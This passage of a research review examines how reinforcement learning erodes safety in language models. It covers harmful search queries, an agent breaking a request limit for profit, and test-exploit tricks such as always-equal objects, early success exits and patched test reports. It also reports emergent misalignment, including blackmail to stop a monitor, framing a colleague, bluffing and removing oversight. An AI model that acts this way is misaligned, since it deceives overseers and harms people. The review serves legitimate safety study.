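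The judge's errors may also have hidden a small drop in refusals. When Yang and colleagues compared the judge with human raters on 100 responses, they found that it often scored a refined follow-up search as a refusal. This would inflate the refusal score of a model that has learned to keep searching.

Models that refused harmful requests in words could still search for the harmful information. The trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal but 22.8 for the safety of its search queries, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 96.0 and 51.0. A test of an agent therefore needs to examine its tool calls as well as its final answer. Yang and colleagues give no matching query scores for the starting models, so these scores alone do not show how much RL contributed.

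### Searching before refusing

The trained models often refused first and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the crime in question. Yang and colleagues therefore added a short trigger that made the models begin a search before they could refuse. With the trigger, the trained models wrote queries that were much more harmful, often several in a row.

The paper reports as its headline result that query safety fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama relative to the starting models. However, these percentages match a comparison of the trained models with and without the trigger. Qwen's query score was 72.3 without the trigger and 22.7 with it, and Llama's was 37.5 without it and 11.4 with it. Both scores in each comparison come from a model that had already been through RL, so the percentages measure the effect of the trigger, not training.

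The starting models also wrote harmful queries when they searched first. Qwen scored 36.1 for query safety in one test and 37.0 in another, and Llama scored 27.6 and 22.5. After PPO training, Qwen averaged about 30 and Llama 17 to 19 across the four versions of the trigger that came before any refusal. By this rough comparison, training lowered query safety by about 6 to 8 points in Qwen and 4 to 11 in Llama. The tests used different sets of prompts and perhaps different versions of the trigger, so the true losses could lie outside these ranges. Yang and colleagues found larger losses with GRPO than with PPO.

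RL may not have weakened refusal, even with the trigger. With the trigger, the starting models had refusal scores of 75.3 (Qwen) and 79.2 (Llama), while the trained models averaged 75 to 76 and 80 to 82, respectively. Yang and colleagues report that all three safety scores fell further in the trained models, but these figures show a clear difference only for the queries. The trigger weakened refusal in both the starting and trained models, and RL seems mainly to have changed what the models searched for.

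That change plausibly happens because RL rewards the model for copying the user's wording into its search queries, which is a good way to find the answer to a factual question. When the request is harmful, the same habit produces a harmful query. This is a version of the task-pressure explanation in which the pressure affects how the model writes queries, not whether it refuses.

### Four checkpoints over 200 steps

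Yang and colleagues followed the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model through 200 steps of GRPO. They measured query safety with the trigger, and accuracy on 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions. In both models, accuracy rose over the run while query safety fell.

They also measured each model's internal activations as it began its first query. They had already defined a "harmful search direction" as the average difference between the starting model's activations before harmful searches and before harmless ones. By step 200, the trained models' activations reached about 2.5 times as far along this direction as the starting models' had.

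An intervention gives some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. When Yang and colleagues shifted the starting models' activations along it while the models answered 271 held-out requests, query safety rose from 36.1 to 64.5 in Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 in Llama. In Qwen, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so a model could move far along it with little change in its tendency to refuse, which fits the steady refusal scores.

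The internal result has several weaknesses:

- The factor of 2.5 is relative to the starting value. A move from 0.02 to 0.05 and a move from 2 to 5 would both count as 2.5 times.
- The intervention worked best at layer 14 in Qwen and layer 20 in Llama, but the 2.5-fold shift was at layers 28 and 24. In Qwen, the same intervention at layer 18 raised query safety only to 41.8.
- The paper defines the direction as harmful minus harmless, so adding it should make searches more harmful. In the intervention, adding it made them safer. The sign may simply have changed between experiments, but as published the two results do not fit together.

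Yang and colleagues describe the changes as progressive. Their four checkpoints in 200 steps would be about 50 steps apart if evenly spaced, but the listed training settings save a copy only every 100 steps, so the actual spacing is unclear. Either spacing is too wide to rule out a sudden loss between checkpoints.

They argue that a lucky seed is unlikely because all 16 configurations gave consistent results, and that greedy decoding makes each score an exact reading of the checkpoint. The agreement across configurations supports a real difference at the end of training, but it does not help date the change because they report curves over training for only two of the models. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but the choice of test prompts still adds error. The standard errors for query safety elsewhere in the paper are 1.6 to 2.5 points. If a model lost 10 points evenly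 over four gaps between checkpoints, it would lose 2.5 points per gap, no more than the largest of those standard errors.

The correlation between accuracy and query safety is also weaker evidence for the effect of task pressure than it appears. Any two measures that move steadily in one direction over four checkpoints will correlate strongly, whatever the cause. KL divergence from the starting model probably rose over the same steps, so drift from that model would fit the curves as well as task pressure does.

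The learning rate could also have affected the shape of the curves. The listed settings specify 1,005 steps, with the learning rate rising over the first 28.5% (about 286 steps). If the 200-step curves come from runs with these settings, the learning rate was still rising at the last checkpoint. If it rose linearly from zero, the learning rates over steps 101 to 200 would add up to about three times the total for steps 1 to 100. Query safety could then appear to fall faster late in the run simply because the later updates were larger.

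### When the starting model has little safety to lose

Zhao and colleagues studied a different starting point. They mainly wanted to test safety mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model learns from its own written reasoning about harmful and harmless prompts. For Qwen3-4B, this stage cut the average attack success rate from 34.1% to 6.6% before any RL.

They then ran GRPO on both the original base models and the mid-trained ones. Each run used 5,000 prompts. In the mixed runs, half were safety prompts and half were general tasks, while the general-only runs had no safety prompts. These runs are not RLVR because the rewards came from a judge model, Qwen3-32B. It scored the answers on a five-point scale, and safety counted only on the safety prompts.

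For the Qwen3-4B base model, the general-only run finished 13.2 safety points below the mixed run. For the mid-trained model, the gap was only 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues call these gaps safety drops, but they are differences between two recipes at the end of training. The base model probably became safer during the general-only run, as other figures in the paper imply (safety here is 100 minus the attack success rate):

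- The mid-trained model started at 93.4, and the paper reports that it improved in the mixed run, so it should have finished above 93.4.
- The base model finished the mixed run 5.9 points lower, so above 87.5.
- It finished the general-only run 13.2 points below that, so above 74.3.
- It had started at 65.9.

The general-only run's safety score therefore rose by at least 8 points with no safety data, provided that the RL scores and the starting scores average the same benchmarks. Using the paper's starting scores on a broader set of benchmarks, the rise is at least 10 points. The 13.2-point gap is best understood as an improvement that the general-only run did not achieve, because a base model has no trained refusal to lose.

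The mid-trained model is more relevant because it began with safe behaviour that RL could have damaged. By the same reasoning, it lost at most about 1.4 points in the general-only run. The safety average is based on fewer than 2,000 prompts, so this difference could be noise. RL without safety prompts caused little or no loss for this model and this reward. The result may not extend to models that learned to refuse in the usual way, through SFT and preference training after pretraining.

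One of the curves does decline. In Zhao and colleagues' mixed run from the Qwen3-1.7B base model, the model lost some of its earlier gains late in training, while the mid-trained model of the same size was more stable. The run rewarded safe answers on half its prompts, so a lack of reward for safety cannot explain the decline. One possible explanation is general instability late in a run. Scores in Latif and colleagues' small safety-training run also seemed to peak before the last checkpoint, but they were too noisy to be sure. Zhao and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used, so it is unclear whether the decline would recur if the run were repeated.

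### Rule-breaking that pays

Shen measured obedience to limits instead of refusal. In the main task, an agent completes computing jobs using its own resources and requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software does not enforce the limit. Shen built the tasks so that an agent can always reach the minimum goal within the limit, but can earn more by breaking it than by any permitted method.

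Task-only training with GRPO made the agent both more capable and less compliant:

| Measure | Before RL | After task-only RL |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task within the limit | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 12 of 48 (25.0%) |
| Broke the limit and earned more than any permitted method could | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 34 of 48 (70.8%) |
| Average work done under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 |
| Average work done when the agent had wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 |

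The 48 attempts consist of two at each of 24 tasks. Even if each pair counts as a single observation, the 95% interval for the fall in compliant completion runs from about 23 to 73 percentage points, so the loss is real for this trained model. The last row shows that the agent also improved at legitimate work. A developer who looked only at reward, or only at tasks without a tight limit, would see only improvement.

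RL seems to have taught this model to go over an allowance much more than to ignore a complete ban. In a further test, Shen varied the limit on 24 new tasks. When the agent could make some outside requests, but fewer than it otherwise would have, the trained model profitably broke the limit in 68 of 96 attempts, compared with 5 for the starting model. When it could make none, the trained model did so in 12 of 96, compared with 1 for the starting model. Refusing a harmful request is closer to obeying a ban than to staying within an allowance, so the fall from 72.9% to 25.0% may exaggerate the danger to refusal.

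The table compares results only from before and after training. Shen also plotted rule-breaking at "selected checkpoints" during longer runs, and varied how many of the training tasks rewarded a violation. After 64 training tasks, the model profitably broke the limit in 39 of 48 attempts if every training task rewarded a violation, but in only 9 of 48 if a quarter of them did. The second figure is barely above the starting model's 6, so a safety test at that point would have made the run look almost harmless. With further training on the same one-quarter mixture, the model profitably broke the limit in 47 of 48 attempts after 128 updates and 256 tasks.

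These counts suggest a slow start followed by a rapid rise, but they are too small to establish it. If the log-odds of a violation had risen steadily with the number of training tasks, the model would have committed about 18 violations at the 64-task test instead of 9. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors before allowing for the repeated attempts at each task, so the underlying change may still have been steady. The starting model already broke the limit profitably in some attempts, so RL could reinforce violations from the beginning.

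### Adding safety to the reward

Yang and colleagues also tried to stop RL from making searches more harmful. During training, a frozen copy of the starting model processed each response up to the point where the search began. They measured how closely the copy's internal state matched the harmful search direction and subtracted 16 times any positive match from the reward. Because the copy never changed, the model could avoid the penalty only by writing something different before the search.

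All the training questions were harmless, yet 9.7% of Qwen's queries and 13.6% of Llama's triggered a penalty. These queries had an average match of about 0.04, which gives a penalty of 0.64 against a maximum reward of 1.0. After 200 steps, query safety with the trigger had risen slightly, from 37.0 to 39.7 for Qwen and from 22.5 to 24.8 for Llama. Refusal scores were 1.3 points lower for Qwen and 4.4 points lower for Llama. The penalty therefore preserved query safety, but there is no sign that it strengthened refusal.

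In Qwen, about 65% of queries triggered the penalty during the first 25 steps, and fewer than 1% did by step 50. This is the most precisely dated change in the study. The model adapted quickly to a strong penalty, but the harmfulness of searches may rise much more slowly in an ordinary run.

As a control, Yang and colleagues replaced the harmful search direction with a random one and found no improvement in query safety. But the random direction never triggered a penalty on the 30,016 training queries, so the control was in effect an ordinary run. It is still useful as a check on the training settings, because the penalised runs used smaller batches than the main runs and a KL penalty ten times as strong. But it did not test whether an equally frequent penalty on an unrelated feature would also have protected the model, a possibility that a stricter causal test would need to rule out.

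Shen used a simpler penalty, subtracting 1 from the reward whenever the agent broke a stated rule. When this penalty applied from the start, the agent completed 44 of 48 tasks within the limit, compared with 35 before training and 12 after task-only training. It also did slightly more work under the limit than the starting model, averaging 0.689 against 0.675.

The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to break the limit. Such a model still broke the limit in 34 of 48 attempts after further training with the penalty, compared with 44 of 48 after further training without it. A model trained with the penalty from the beginning broke the limit in 4 of 48. The early and late versions used different test sets, and the late version had a harder starting point, so the gap is not an exact measure of the effect of delay. It still suggests that a developer who detects a loss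 early in a run has a better chance of preventing it than of reversing it later.

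## Evidence from runs where the model learns to exploit the reward

If refusal weakens because the model learns to exploit the reward, it should not begin to weaken before the first rewarded exploits. Checking this requires knowing when exploitation began and when safety changed in the same run. Researchers can date exploitation fairly well, but their dates for changes in safety are much rougher, and nearly all of them concern broader misconduct rather than refusal.

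### Dating the onset of exploitation

To tell when a model starts exploiting its reward, researchers need a second score that is independent of the training reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with GRPO and compared several answer checkers. In some runs, a small language model rechecked the answers that fixed rules had rejected. At each checkpoint, they sampled answers to 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o score them as well.

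After extra training for the job, one of the small checkers judged a fixed set of answers more accurately than before. In the run that used it, the training reward rose well above the score GPT-4o gave, starting at about 450 iterations. The model had learned to pass by submitting a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of the run. With the other checkers, the training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close together.

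Exploitation became common at iteration 450 but may have begun much earlier. On 1,000 problems, a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points, so exploits in 1% of answers would not be detectable. Checkers also make ordinary mistakes, and the fixed rules tested by Huang and colleagues rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. A steady gap between the two scores is therefore not a sign of exploitation, though a growing gap may be.

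Another method is to count exploits. *SimHack* (2026) defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are exploits. This threshold is late for testing whether refusal falls before exploitation begins. In the earlier worked example, exploits took 66 steps to rise from 1% to 50% of answers, so a fall in refusal during those steps would seem to come first even though exploitation had already begun. *SimHack* also found that models with a higher exploit rate before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner, and that the same starting model could reach it at very different times under different training recipes.

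*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines both methods. It defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which two smoothed signals both pass their thresholds. One signal is the gap between the flawed reward and a clean one, and the other measures shortcut use among high-scoring answers. The paper repeats the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and keeps the most frequent onset step. Other researchers can reproduce a step found this way, but not one judged by eye from a noisy plot.

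Other changes often coincide with the start of cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward levelled off in two models when cheating began and dropped in two others. If refusal weakened at that point, the cause could be the exploits or a wider decline in the model's abilities.

### The AI Security Institute's runs

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published the most detailed open study of what happens after a model learns to exploit its reward, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom. They tried to reproduce in open models a result that Anthropic had reported for its own models. They used OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion.

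The models wrote programs for competition problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Passing the tests earned four-fifths of the maximum reward, and using the required format earned the rest. Golechha and colleagues planted three loopholes in the testing software. A program could pass without solving the problem if it:

- defined an object that counts as equal to anything
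- exited with a success code before the tests ran
- added a configuration file that changed the test report to "passed".

In the prompted setting, the instructions described the loopholes and prohibited their use. Golechha and colleagues trained each model with KL penalty strengths of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. In the document setting, they taught the model about the loopholes by training it on roughly 70,000 synthetic articles and posts, then briefly instruction-tuned it. They then ran RL without hints or a KL penalty, using two seeds per model.

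In most runs, the model learned to exploit the tests. In the prompted setting, all four models did so at most of the penalty strengths. In the document setting, both OLMo models did so, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

Wider misalignment was much less consistent. The table shows four of the most misaligned prompted runs and all four document runs that learned to exploit. The last two columns give results from tests set in a fictional workplace. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes its versions of both. In Monitor Disruption, the model could use blackmail to stop a new system that would detect misalignment. In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant that could gain influence by blaming a human manager for an invented compliance violation.

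| Run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, prompted, no KL penalty | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| OLMo 7B, prompted, KL penalty 0.02 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| OLMo 32B, prompted, no KL penalty | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted, no KL penalty | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 7B, documents, seed 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
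| OLMo 7B, documents, seed 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| OLMo 32B, documents, seed 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| OLMo 32B, documents, seed 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Frame Colleague accounts for most of the misalignment in the OLMo models. The highest overall score in the table, 12.8%, belongs to the first OLMo 7B document run, and 84% of it comes from that one test. Without Frame Colleague, the second seed looks worse than the first, with an average of 7.0% against 4.0%. (The published overall scores equal the sum of the four rates divided by six. Golechha and colleagues say they dropped two of the original six tests, so an average over the remaining four would be half as high again.)

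A configuration error combined the two settings by giving the document-trained models the prompts that described the loopholes. All of these models learned to exploit the tests, but the effects on misalignment were equally mixed. One OLMo 7B run then framed its colleague in 71% of trials, while GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned than its comparison models.

Comparing runs with different KL penalties does little to separate the effects of exploitation from those of prior drift. In a set of OLMo 32B runs, models with a weaker penalty learned to exploit sooner. Since the penalty slows both exploitation and drift, varying it cannot show which one matters. Golechha and colleagues saw more misalignment in a 32B run without a penalty than in one with a penalty of 0.02, but they had too few seeds to draw a conclusion. The two prompted OLMo 7B runs in the table, which differ in the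 same way, have nearly identical scores.

### Why these runs do not show a simultaneous onset

Golechha and colleagues tested only one run, an OLMo 7B run from the document setting, for misalignment at every checkpoint. For every other result, they chose by hand a single checkpoint just after exploitation peaked. A test at that point can show that an exploiting model is misaligned, but not when it became misaligned. For example, if exploitation peaked at step 200, the result would be the same whether misalignment had appeared at step 20, before any exploits, or at step 199.

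A claim that the two began together therefore depends on one run, which Golechha and colleagues describe as one of their most misaligned. The published Frame Colleague rates are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 trials per test. With that many trials, an exact test could not detect a rise from 2% until the rate reached about 10%, so even this run cannot show precisely when a slow rise began.

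The control runs used the same kind of training with the loopholes closed. In the document setting, the OLMo 7B control also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which made the increase in the first OLMo 7B run less clearly significant. Some of that increase probably came from RL itself or from the earlier training on documents. The increase on Frame Colleague alone remained significant for both OLMo models. In the prompted setting, the controls all had a KL penalty of 0.02, so a run with no penalty differs from them in both the loopholes and the penalty.

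Training on the documents alone raised the overall misalignment scores of OLMo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before RL began, so some of their misalignment came before any exploit. A comparison with the original models would therefore date the start of misalignment before the first exploit.

In one longer OLMo 32B run, the model learned to exploit the reward, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned to exploit the reward again. If misalignment fell and rose over the same steps, that would be better evidence that it is linked to exploitation than a single rise in both, but the report gives no misalignment scores for that cycle.

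None of the four tests measures how often the model refuses harmful requests. They measure what the model says it would like to do, or what it does when it could benefit from harming someone. Such behavior and refusal do not always change together, as the GPT-4o model that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code shows. Golechha and colleagues have published some of their checkpoints, so other researchers could measure refusal on them without repeating the training.

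### Two later studies with opposite results

Jose and Stastny found that misalignment rose as exploitation began. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so exploiting the tests was often the only way to pass. They did five prompted runs and four document runs for each condition, and plotted exploitation and misalignment over training steps. Misalignment did not rise comparably in runs where the model never learned to exploit the tests.

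The agreement between the two curves is less precise than it sounds, because a whole run lasted only 24 steps and the plots average over several runs. In the document setting, nearly every run was exploiting the tests after 10 to 15 steps, and misalignment stopped rising once almost all answers were exploits. Jose and Stastny point out that GRPO has almost nothing left to learn from by then. But if the weights have nearly stopped changing, drift has nearly stopped too, so the plateau fits both explanations.

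Better evidence comes from runs where the training prompt included a line telling the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. These models also learned to exploit the tests, but ended up about as aligned as models that never did. General movement away from the starting model would not obviously produce this difference between runs with and without the line, although Jose and Stastny do not report how far each model moved. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on OLMo 7B and found no clear benefit.

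This study also comes closer to measuring refusal. The misalignment score averages ten numbers, one of them a rating of how far the model cooperates with people who want to misuse it. Some of the test scenarios involve requests for drug synthesis or weapons. Models that exploited the reward scored worse on most of the ten, but the published curve over training shows only the average, so readers can't tell from it when any change in cooperation with misuse occurred.

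In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open-weight model, on a more varied set of coding tasks with many possible exploits. They gave the models no documents or hints about the exploits and used no KL penalty. Both models learned to exploit the tasks, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Both before and after training, scores were close to zero on six misalignment tests, including one for cooperation with malicious users, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the Monitor Disruption test.

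Both models did become misaligned after supervised training on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied tasks may teach a collection of separate tricks instead of a general habit of misconduct, or that the documents and hints in other studies link exploitation to bad character. They also say their training may have been too weak. Whatever the explanation, a model can exploit its reward for much of a run without becoming broadly misaligned, so the start of exploitation is not a reliable sign of when safety is lost. The literature may also over-represent cases where exploitation led to misalignment. A commenter on the post reported that several earlier attempts to produce misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished.

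### Slower under RL than under SFT

Models take more training steps to become misaligned through RL than through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad advice or insecure code. They plotted one such run beside one SFT run, and misalignment appeared in far fewer steps under SFT. The comparison is loose, because a step of SFT and one of RL can contain different amounts of data. SFT also shows the model complete bad answers to copy, while RL only scores answers the model wrote itself.

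Under RL, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, a pattern that did not appear in the SFT experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour has more influence when it learns from its own answers. But RL can also remove refusal quickly. Cao (2025) found in *Fight Fire with Fire* that refusal can vanish within about 50 steps when harmful compliance itself earns the reward.

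Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on data with different shares of insecure code. The tendency to write insecure code rose above its baseline at a slightly lower share than broader kinds of misalignment did. This fits the idea that misconduct spreads outwards from the trained behaviour, but the comparison is between separate models, so it does not show that insecure coding came first within any one run.

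A separate experiment did follow a model over time as it learned to exploit. A lenient grader missed changes to the tests in a set of coding tasks, and by the end of training an o3-mini model was cheating about 80% of the time. A control run used the same tasks with a stricter grader and hardly cheated at all. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but narrower tests separated them:

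- The cheating model became more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, while the control became less likely to.
- It also became more willing to remove safety oversight when that helped it reach a goal.

The runs differed only in the grader, so general drift from RL on coding tasks is unlikely to explain the gap. But there was one run of each kind, and neither test measured refusal.

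### When an outcome reward teaches a model to bluff

In these studies, researchers observed an exploit and then looked for side effects. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tried to predict from the reward itself whether a model would become dishonest. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program checks, or it can answer "correct", which is rewarded without a check. When the function is buggy, bluffing with "correct" always earns the reward, while an honest attempt earns it only if the input makes the function fail.

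Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a working input, and p the share of the model's attempts that work. Suppose that the model writes eight answers about a buggy function. Four are bluffs and four are honest attempts, three of which work, so p is 0.75. If b and r are both 1, the group's average reward is 7/8, or 0.875. Each bluff gets an advantage of +0.125, and the attempts average −0.125, so training favours bluffing even though the model usually finds the bug. If r is 2, the average reward is 1.25, and the advantages become −0.25 for bluffs and +0.25 on average for attempts. The direction depends on whether pr/b is above or below 1. (Bottman and Oblomkov did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.)

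The training set also contains functions that really are correct. Training on those makes the model more likely to answer "correct", and some of this carries over to the buggy ones. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o · c) / (W_t · b).

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model is on buggy and correct functions, respectively, and c is how much more reward the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct function. The coupling s measures how strongly training on correct functions changes the verdict on buggy ones, and comes from gradient inner products like those Barakat and colleagues use.

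In the example with r = 2, the left side is 1.5. If the model is equally undecided on both kinds of function, and if c = b and s = 1, then κ is 1 and the threshold is 2, so honesty falls. Once the model has nearly settled its verdicts on correct functions and W_o is a tenth of W_t, the threshold drops to 1.1 and honesty starts to recover. Honesty can therefore fall and then recover even though the reward stays the same.

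Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simpler rule, pr/b > 1, on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters in seven conditions: four with logic puzzles, two with code and one with school maths. No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items. They measured most of the boundaries with a single seed.

The early dip also appeared in these runs. In logic-puzzle runs just above the threshold, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. In the training samples, it began rising again around steps 29 to 34. In the code runs at a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Testing only the final checkpoint would have missed the dip in the logic-puzzle runs and made the loss in the code runs look permanent.

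Runs just below the threshold could stay honest or collapse. Practice raises the success rate, so honesty can recover if the model's attempts improve before bluffs replace them. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with a real checker stayed honest and two ended in between. Two seeds at a ratio of 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, but only one avoided collapse, so a few early checkpoints may not show how a run will end.

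Setting the reward for honesty too high can also make models report bugs that aren't there. After 100 steps at a ratio of 3, the two code models called about half of the correct functions buggy. Developers who add a reward for refusing harmful requests could face a similar problem if the reward also leads the model to refuse harmless ones.

### Admitting ignorance and refusing harm

In the school-maths test, the model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for saying "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three rewards puts this in the earlier form, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ, so the threshold is λ = p/(1 − p). The starting model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which gives a threshold of about 2.3. With a much larger penalty, the model learns to say "I don't know" even to problems it could solve. Because abstaining earns the guaranteed reward in this test, a collapse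 means the model falsely claims ignorance rather than bluffing.

An ordinary outcome reward has no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Consistent with this, Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 result by Song and colleagues, who found that RL made models less likely to decline unanswerable maths problems. Adding such problems to the training set, with a reward for declining them, restored the behaviour.

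Refusing a harmful request differs from admitting ignorance, because the model may know the answer. A model that becomes more likely to be right has good reason to say "I don't know" less often, but its improved skills don't justify complying with a request for a weapon. A model could therefore lose its willingness to admit ignorance and still refuse harmful requests, or the reverse.

Honesty and refusal also receive different training signals. Honesty recovered in the code runs because the training set included buggy functions and the model was rewarded for judging them honestly. A typical maths or coding run has no comparable examples that reward refusal.

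Spillover from other prompts can change behaviour quickly. In a code run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model only on buggy functions. Before training, it called 80% of correct functions correct, but by step 30 it called none of them correct. This was a single run, and the two kinds of function differ by only a small edit, so training on one strongly affected the other. A maths problem and a harmful request have much less in common, so the spillover between them could be far weaker.

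## Evidence from entropy, reasoning length and internal refusal signals

A model's internal state or writing habits might change before its refusal rate does. Training software can log entropy and reasoning length at every step, and researchers can read a refusal signal from the activations of any saved checkpoint. However, most studies of these measures were not designed to find when a model loses refusal. The two that track entropy through RL include no harmful prompts, those that locate refusal within an answer test finished models, and the clearest record of a drifting refusal direction comes from SFT rather than RL.

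### Entropy on the training task

Entropy can collapse within a few hundred steps. *ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a new training method with a baseline, an ordinary GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy in the baseline run fell from 0.97 to below 0.03 by step 250. If the decline was exponential, entropy halved about every 50 steps. A developer who saved a checkpoint every 100 steps would have only two from the whole decline. With the new method, entropy was still about 0.15 at step 250. Responses were also shorter with the new method, at about 420 tokens by step 500, compared with more than 800 for the baseline.

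Entropy collapse can be avoided. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model with different settings. Raising the number of weight updates per batch of answers from one to four lowered the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. Training on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000 varied ones lowered it from 0.118 to 0.024. GRPO normally stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% within a batch. With this limit set at 28%, entropy rose during training and ended at 0.54. The timing of a collapse therefore depends on settings with no obvious connection to refusal.

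Falling entropy is also not just a sign that the model is learning, because accuracy on maths improved as much as in the ordinary run when Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting level of about 0.37. That starting level is well below the 0.97 that Bi and colleagues measured for the same model on other problems, so a fixed threshold such as 0.1 would not mark the same point in every run.

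The fall in entropy comes mainly from tokens in answers that earned an above-average reward. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the model samples the most likely one in an answer with an advantage of +1. The update changes the three logits (the scores that determine the probabilities) in the proportions +0.20, −0.15 and −0.05, so the most likely token becomes even more likely. An advantage of −1 reverses all three changes. Since the model samples the most likely token most often, updates on rewarded answers tend to concentrate probability and updates on penalised answers tend to spread it. To test this, Jin and colleagues trained one model only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and its entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.88 for a model trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less.

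### Entropy on harmful prompts

Harmful requests lie outside the training domain, where entropy seems to fall less. Jin and colleagues compared maths problems from AIME 2024 with prompts from IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. Entropy fell on both sets during training, but it fell further on the maths problems. If harmful requests behave like the IF-Eval prompts, the drop in entropy shown in the training log is larger than the drop on harmful requests.

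The comparison is only a rough guide, because it measured entropy on the prompt tokens, which shows how well the model could predict the wording of a question, not how varied its answers were. It also covers only one model.

In the same study, 22.7% of the model's answers to IF-Eval prompts followed the instructions before training, and the model succeeded at least once in 64 attempts on 80.5% of the prompts. After GRPO with one update per batch, the average success rate had risen to 30.2%, but the share of prompts with at least one success had fallen to 72.9%. The model had become more reliable on some prompts and lost its occasional successes on others. The loss-of-diversity explanation predicts the same kind of split for refusal, with rates moving towards 0% on some prompts and 100% on others.

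However, entropy on the training task did not predict how far this narrowing went. The run that ended with the highest entropy, 0.88, succeeded at least once on only 62.1% of IF-Eval prompts, while the run that ended at 0.015 did so on 71.6%. This comparison is imprecise because the scores come from each run's best checkpoint and the entropy values from its last steps. Still, a developer who sees stable entropy on maths can't assume that answers to other kinds of prompt are as varied as before.

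In a model that refuses reliably, losing refusal should first raise entropy on harmful prompts. If the model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, the choice between refusing and complying has an entropy of 0.20 nats, which rises to 0.67 at 60% refusal. Entropy falls as refusal weakens only when the model already complies more often than it refuses. Logging entropy on harmful prompts could therefore help show whether loss of diversity is the cause. Rising entropy would count against that explanation, while entropy falling together with refusal would support it.

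Neither study can show which of these happens. Jin and colleagues tested maths, coding and instruction following, and Bi and colleagues tested maths, science and general knowledge.

### Where in an answer refusal fails

Longer reasoning can weaken refusal only if the text a model writes before its answer affects whether it refuses. Three studies place the loss of refusal at different points. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes models that generate justifications for complying partway through their reasoning, and then comply. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) finds that the refusal signal drops at the first token the model generates. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) finds that the signal stays high during the reasoning and drops at the end.

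| Study | Where refusal weakens | Models measured most closely | How those models learned to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | First generated token | DeepSeek-R1 distilled models (7B, 8B and 14B) | Imitating a stronger model's reasoning |
| Yong and Bach | During the reasoning | s1.1-7B | SFT on 1,000 worked examples |
| Yin and colleagues | Last few tokens of the reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 distilled models (7B and 8B) | Imitating a stronger model's reasoning |

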